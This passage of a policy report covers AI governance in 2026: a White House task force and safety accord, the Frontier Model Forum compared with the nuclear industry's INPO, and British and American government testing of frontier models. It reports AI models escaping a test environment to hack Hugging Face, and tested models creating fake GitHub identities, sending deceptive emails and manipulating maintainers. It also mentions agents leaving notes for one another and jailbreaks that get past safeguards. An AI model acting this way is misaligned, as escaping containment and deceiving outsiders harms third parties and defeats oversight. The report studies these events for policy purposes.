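On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a body to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among the other members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

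Trump described the task force's job as keeping the United States ahead in AI while protecting the interests of all Americans. His announcement gave it no authority to inspect a company, halt a model or fine anyone. Its membership may still matter. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and Ferguson runs the FTC, so both know how the government punishes companies for misleading investors and customers. Ferguson could open such a case under the FTC's existing authority.

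The Justice Department created a separate task force under a memorandum of 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties as coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, advising on legislation and serving as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Its stated targets include fraud by companies, which could in principle cover false claims about safety. But its duties under the memorandum also include supporting proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

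On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates for carrying out the accord. According to the White House's statement, reported by CNA (2026), each company had until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls to keep models from reaching digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the statement said each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

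The News International overstates the commitment by calling these "firm deadlines", since the statement includes the words "will aim". The original accord set no dates or consequences, and the December meeting added only dates. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies were to hire auditors a month before they had to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors would examine. During that month, an auditor could help set the standards, or could have little to measure the company against.

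The dates are still an improvement on 2023, when the companies gave none. As with the Seoul frameworks, outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to learn what the auditor concluded unless the company publishes it. In early December the first deadline was still weeks away, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

### A first draft of law, or a way to avoid one

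The White House text called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies expected them to lapse once regulation arrived. Parts of the 2026 accord could also be a step towards regulation. Legislators drafting a frontier AI law could adopt the accord's four layers and add penalties for false reports and a public regulator for the auditors, using the law on company accounts as a guide. Arnold & Porter note that lawmakers and agencies often base their rules on what an industry already does.

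The first evidence for the other reading is that Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI more than three years after the first pledges. A government can obtain pledges with little effort and announce progress without a fight in Congress. Companies can then argue that a law would duplicate what they are already doing, much as the NIH guidelines may have weakened the case for the biotechnology bills of 1977 and 1978.

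It is much less clear whether the pledges caused the delay. Congress had no agreed bill before July 2023, and Gulf News was already reporting then that lawmakers might never agree on binding rules. The first pledges were mainly a response to that inaction. They may have relieved some of the pressure to legislate afterwards, but there is no good way to measure how much, and California legislators were evidently not satisfied with promises.

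The suspicion fits the 2026 accord better. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into real systems, and such events tend to prompt legislation. The president who signed it had resisted new safety rules, whereas Biden's staff had asked for legislation while collecting the 2023 pledges. The accord's line about codifying the steps gives no date and commits nobody to support a bill.

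A pledge can also serve both purposes at different times, whatever its signatories intended. Companies that sign one to avoid a law have still called its terms reasonable and agreed to follow them, which makes it harder for them to tell a later Congress that the same requirements are impossible. They can still oppose enforcement, meaning a regulator with the right to read the auditor's report and penalise a company for ignoring it.

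## Industry safety bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

At the White House in July 2023, seven AI companies promised, among other things, to join a forum for developing common safety standards. Five days later, four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum. It is an industry body, so its members answer to one another rather than to a government. American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a similar body for nuclear safety, in 1979, and several writers now urge AI companies to copy INPO.

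### Why competitors police one another

A serious accident at one company can damage all its competitors, because the public often cannot tell them apart. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished its owner from the industry as a whole.

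Companies also want to forestall regulation, since lawmakers who lose trust in an industry tend to write rules for all of it. Without that threat, trade associations gain little from policing their members. Nash observes that environmental codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

A shared reputation is hard to protect, though, because every company benefits from it whether or not it helps protect it. Lenox (2004) discusses the resulting problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Some companies benefit without joining. The worst performers have a reason to join, because membership makes them look like the others. Members may also formally adopt the code but skip the costly work if nobody checks.

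### Three Mile Island and the institute

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made much the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other owners, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

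President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that meeting federal requirements was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The electricity companies founded INPO before the end of 1979, though no law required it.

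INPO sends teams of experienced plant staff, some on loan from other utilities, to evaluate each plant. In 1991 they visited about every 17 months. The teams judge how well the plant meets objectives broader and stricter than the rules of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but let the company decide how to meet them. INPO also collects reports of malfunctions and sends the lessons to every member, which addresses the failure of communication before Three Mile Island. In June 1989, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina wrongly connected a cable and knocked out two pumps. INPO circulated an account of the mistake that September.

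INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it relies on their chief executives. INPO ends each evaluation with a score from 1 (best) to 5. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives every company's scores by name. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

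Insurance adds a financial penalty. INPO gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned mutual insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

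Devanney also traces INPO's origin to the reactor owners' shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. This probably overstates the effect of that liability in 1979, when each reactor's contribution was capped at $5 million. The owners had more to lose from public hostility and new federal rules.

### The regulator behind the institute

The NRC can fine a company or close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Such disclosures are rare, but a chief executive who ignores INPO has to consider that one might happen.

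The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best test of how much INPO could do alone. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then took his criticism of the company's recovery plan to the company's board, and the company's two most senior executives left in early 1988. Peer pressure removed the managers, which the NRC had not done, but only after the NRC had shut the plant. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Claims Journal that INPO works without federal authority or costly penalties.

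INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. It told the GAO that publishing them would make companies defensive and less candid, and would encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. Since August 1990 the NRC's inspectors at each plant have had to read the evaluations, but they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release INPO's reports on malfunctions to a public interest group.

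The public can lose information when INPO warns the industry privately. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC chose not to issue a public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry, as it had after the Brunswick error. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The NRC had also cut one kind of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

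### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. Camacho describes a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

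It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The regulator also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, more than a decade after INPO's founding, when owners were closing weak plants and several states were opening their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised the plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

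Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can run well while a dangerous fault develops. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor federal inspectors had found it.

No American commercial reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this record cannot show what prevented them. INPO's system for sharing lessons among plants is the part of its work most likely to have helped, because the lack of such a system contributed directly to that accident.

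### A safety body without sanctions

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is a better test because many companies stayed out of it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed itself once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

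Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. INPO avoids some of this problem because the insurer and the regulator impose the penalties.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in the sample in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The other companies were the comparison group.

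They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept a plant from looking badly run just because it was large or in a high-emission branch.

Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than comparable companies in the same branch of the industry. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

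The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left, so there was little change to measure. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox conclude more firmly that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions. They did not test whether it reduced accidents at work or unexpected releases.

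The industry later moved towards outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving the programme. He concludes that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

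### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by its member companies. In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for outside research and is separate from the Forum's operating budget. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founders in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum aims to identify good practice and support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It has published a technical report on how to test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its shorter briefs cover subjects such as the risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and how to report the results of biological safety tests. These documents can help a new developer or a government drafting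 standards, much as INPO's shared lessons help a plant manager, but companies are free to ignore them.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
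- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

The Forum's information-sharing arrangement resembles INPO's system for reporting malfunctions, and it makes sense for the same reason, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, confirmed in a June 2026 hearing statement that the information goes through a private channel, and noted that the Forum publishes some of its work on risks (Meserole 2026).

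The Forum has much less power over its members. The agreement is voluntary and its full text is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The Forum's three tasks do not include inspecting or scoring members. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer may also choose to brief the government about a new risk and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage this. It distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an incident within a set time.

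No public account describes the Forum as having a significant role in the response to the AI incidents of 2026. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Forum's private channel may have carried warnings about this and similar cases, but the companies disclosed the cases individually.

The Forum was also not prominent in the calls to slow down, although they came from the heads of its member companies. According to the L.A. Times, Demis Hassabis of Google proposed in July self-regulation based on a system in the financial industry, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, records that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and that OpenAI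 endorsed a slower pace without giving specifics. Antitrust law may be one reason the companies made these decisions individually, since an agreement among competitors to delay their products could look like an illegal restriction of supply.

### The case for copying the nuclear model

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, much as nuclear utilities were after Three Mile Island, and should regulate themselves before an accident destroys their credibility. He still considers government regulation essential. David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a member of INPO's advisory board, made a similar case in the L.A. Times a month earlier. He wrote that the big AI companies would need to build an oversight consortium, but did not mention the Forum.

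Bhardwaj's argument is weakest on competition. He warns that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. In 1979 most nuclear utilities held regional monopolies and state officials approved their prices, so a careless utility could not take its neighbour's customers, and the neighbour had no reason to copy it. AI companies do compete for customers, and some advertise their safety as an advantage. An accident at one might send business to another.

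King and Lenox drew on Rees to explain why INPO had succeeded where Responsible Care had not. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish offenders. The comparison below combines their explanation with the nuclear history above.

| Condition | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| One accident harms every member | Yes | Partly |
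| Few members | Yes | Yes |
| Every major company belongs | Yes, among existing US plants | No: xAI was not among the founders or the 2024 entrants, and leading Chinese developers are outside |
| Little competition for customers | Yes, at its founding | No |
| Peers inspect each member | Yes | No |
| Chief executives see one another's scores | Yes | No known scores |
| Insurers use the results | Yes | No known link |
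| A regulator can close a member's operations | Yes | No general federal licensing power |

The Forum has a small membership and some common interest in avoiding an accident. It could start inspecting and scoring its members without waiting for Congress, though rivals would be reluctant to show one another their models. Victor expects few companies to lend key staff or risk their trade secrets. He suggests instead hiring engineers who are worried about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay.

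The companies cannot supply the last condition, the threat of government regulation, themselves. In a KPBS interview, Victor again warned that this threat is missing. He gave the example of the electricity companies, which organised to make the grid more reliable after a major blackout because they expected stricter rules otherwise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the NRC's power to revoke licences as an important backstop, and cites the view that self-regulation lasts only as long as the threat of more regulation.

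In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Hashim called the result a de facto licensing regime, but complained that officials had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. Utilities knew which rules the NRC could enforce against them, whereas an AI company that follows the Forum's advice cannot be sure this will satisfy the White House.

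The nuclear industry is now testing INPO's model on companies that look more like AI developers. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though many are years from generating electricity and others may join later. Meanwhile, the NRC is reducing its oversight on White House instructions. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's own safety culture, and he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC withdraws much further, INPO will have to bring in the start-ups with less of the federal pressure that backed it at Peach Bottom.

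## Government testing of private AI models by agreement

Government scientists have examined some of the models built by members of the Frontier Model Forum, which does not inspect them itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. Neither body owns a frontier model or has a legal right to demand access to one, so both depend on agreements with the developers.

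### What a company agrees to

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release and to conduct joint research. The government did not publish the agreements. The fullest official description is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the government did not disclose what controls it might impose in response to a test result.

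No public document sets a minimum time for these tests. If testers see a model late, they can examine the version customers will get, but the company has little time left to fix anything. Earlier testing leaves time for repairs, but the model will change before anyone uses it.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it is able to help, and a thief or a persistent user may get past the refusals. Testers therefore measure the underlying ability first and try to break the safeguards separately. Some companies have given testers more access than this, including OpenAI, which reported in September 2025 that it had given British testers prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system.

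The developer receives the findings and decides what to change. NIST calls the intended result "voluntary product improvements". Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, so officials outside CAISI also learn the results. The public sees only what the institutes choose to publish.

A company can legally refuse to take part, but it loses free expert scrutiny and perhaps some official goodwill, which proved valuable in June 2026.

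### Britain's early difficulty in getting access

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million, and in June chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. By his account, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI when he arrived. Also in June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and at a summit at Bletchley Park leading developers agreed that governments should test models before release.

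Those promises did not specify what "access" meant. A company could keep its word by letting officials type questions into a nearly finished product, but the institute wanted enough time and the ability to test without the safeguards. Companies worried about leaks and delays, and about every government wanting its own tests. Politico reported in April 2024 that, among the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

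Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024, a year after Sunak's announcement. The institute took its present name in February 2025, and that year it had more than 100 technical staff.

### The American agreements

The Biden administration announced an American institute in November 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

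An early joint test by the two institutes shows that a bad result could do little to delay a release. In autumn 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. They published this in November, about four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. No rule required the company to wait. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, though, so holding back this one might have achieved little.

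A test in 2025 went better. CAISI's researchers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate, since the repair was quick and customers would have blamed it for an attack.

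CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of still-unreleased models. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part, but the five it listed did not include Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to suit the new administration's priorities.

The institute was less secure than this record suggests. It had no permanent basis in law, because Congress had passed none of the bills to establish one. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to become its director. He held the job for four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

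### The order of 2 June 2026

The day before NIST announced the May agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews of new models. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities. But the order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), was voluntary. It gave several departments 60 days to complete two tasks.

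One was to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. The other was to design a framework with developers, under which a company can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
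2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical systems.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a company that grants two days of access has still taken part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that the period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Under the order, the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

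In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official says that the White House completed the framework by its deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

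The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and when the legal site Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on 13 October. The framework exists in writing and the largest companies have accepted it, but it is not publicly known whether any model has been through a full review under it.

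Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies will review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that are nearly ready for release.

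The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff, but it could also mean government employees. If Nolan is right, this limit would be the framework's most intrusive term, because companies use their strongest models internally long before they sell them.

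People who agree on little else have objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers and makers of open models fear that customers will prefer products the government appears to have approved.

Congress argued for ten months before passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, mostly over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The June order gave an intelligence agency the deciding role in AI without any such debate. It made the Commerce Department, whose institute had done the testing, one of those to be consulted. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a rival plan, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

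The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of that earlier argument, published a more technical complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider qualified to catch mistakes. She proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not rely on money from AI developers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar arrangement when the University of California ran Los Alamos for it.

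### Two British tests

The British institute's work in 2026 is good evidence that a government body can learn a lot about AI models it does not own. In April it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had alarmed Washington. Its researchers had built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. They estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

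Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target. Still, the institute's test let officials compare models from different companies on the same task, a comparison no single developer was well placed to provide.

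The institute made the other finding by accident. In July it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reports. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate software maintainers.

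Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than the other, since the actions came from a few connected behaviours and a single bad run could produce many of them. The institute's researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. They began building network controls and real-time monitoring afterwards.

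The institute learned something that tests in a sealed environment might never have revealed, but people outside the test bore some of the consequences. The AEC made a comparable mistake in 1955, when its staff partly melted the small Idaho reactor during a deliberate test. Government testers of a dangerous technology need their own safety rules, whether the technology is publicly or privately owned.

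### Who decided whether a model came out

The testing agreements gave nobody the power to block a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a power from outside the agreements, ordering Anthropic by letter to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model for the general public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

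The two sides disagree about the reason. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts:

- David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.
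- Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws. The government already knew about them, and other public models could find them too.

Outsiders cannot settle this without the test results. The government's case looks weaker because it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was already in a public dispute with the company and celebrated the order.

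The legal basis was also uncertain. The department did not publish it, but Rozenshtein thinks it was probably the 2018 export control law, which officials had never before enforced against access to an AI model. That law had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend it to them.

The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and both models were back the next day. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and had also called for protection against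 arbitrary decisions.

On 26 June, while those controls were still in force, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the company's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials responded. The company called the step voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber risk.

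OpenAI agreed to the request, but a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight, so it is hard to classify the agreement as either a pledge or compliance with an order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing powers a "backdoor licensing regime".

The British institute had no such influence. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without first submitting it for British testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The decision was apparently the company's, though it may have been guessing at what the US government wanted. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

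In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute predicts more refusals and calls any British strategy that relies on the UK's testing institute for more than two years "unserious". That is probably too harsh, since the testing institute's skills would remain useful on other models. But British access had depended on the goodwill of a few American companies, and the US government now had views about whom those companies should help. The University of Surrey has publicised a paper advising Britain to negotiate access with other governments instead of through commercial contracts.

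### Compared with the AEC's contractors

The AEC's contracts with the companies that ran its plants gave it the right to inspect the plants frequently, and as owner it could also order the companies to stop operating them. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the government would close four plutonium reactors because the country had enough plutonium. General Electric ran three of them, at Hanford, and the government did not need its consent to close them.

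AI testers see much less than AEC inspectors, who could examine a plant on any working day. A testing institute usually receives a nearly finished model for a short time. OpenAI said it had used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to attack GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it. No institute can match that in 30 days, so testers also depend on what the company tells them.

Testing just before release also misses what happens earlier in development. Chatham House observes that such checks do not control or slow the development of new models. The break-in at Hugging Face in July involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a pre-release review would have come too late. According to Nolan's summary of a talk by two OpenAI researchers, the trouble began in early May, when AI agents in an internal evaluation started leaving notes for one another.

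Ownership gave the AEC both the knowledge and the power to act on it. In the United States in 2026, the two were separate. CAISI had tested dozens of models but could not delay any of them. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, did halt two models, but according to public accounts its evidence came from a private company. Even an agency with both knowledge and power can go ahead against its own experts' advice, as the AEC did with the Fermi reactor.

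The government can test open AI models without an agreement because anyone can download them. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as the American models it tested to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. However, the government could test the models this way only after their release, when no order could have recalled the copies.

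### Whether asking built expertise sooner

Asking companies for access probably built expertise sooner than waiting for a law would have. The British institute was testing an unreleased model about a year after the first promises, and the American one was doing so a few months later. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and Congress had no agreed bill in 2023. A good law passed that summer would have worked better than the promises, because companies could not have spent a year deciding what access meant.

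Legislators do not always need experts before they pass a law, however. The AEC's staff learned to license private reactors by judging one application after another. Officials with a legal right to examine AI models could have learned the same way, and they would have seen every developer's models, not just those of developers who agreed to testing.

Voluntary testing has also built only narrow expertise. Testers have become good at measuring what a finished model can do and how easily its safeguards break. They have had less chance to learn how companies secure their weights or supervise models during training, which is where several of the 2026 incidents began. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, which NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued in autumn 2026. They include shutting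 down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government.

The practices drew on CAISI's testing, so the agreements had by then produced something a legislature could use. A House bill introduced that November, which MeriTalk describes, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for 30 days, the same period as in the June order.

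## Laws that bind private AI developers

A government can gain legal power over a frontier AI model without owning it or getting its developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has been able to demand documents from AI companies, examine their models and fine the companies. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These statutes are the strongest evidence that governments can do more than make requests of private developers, though most of the American ones don't include the power to stop a developer.

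### What the European Commission can demand

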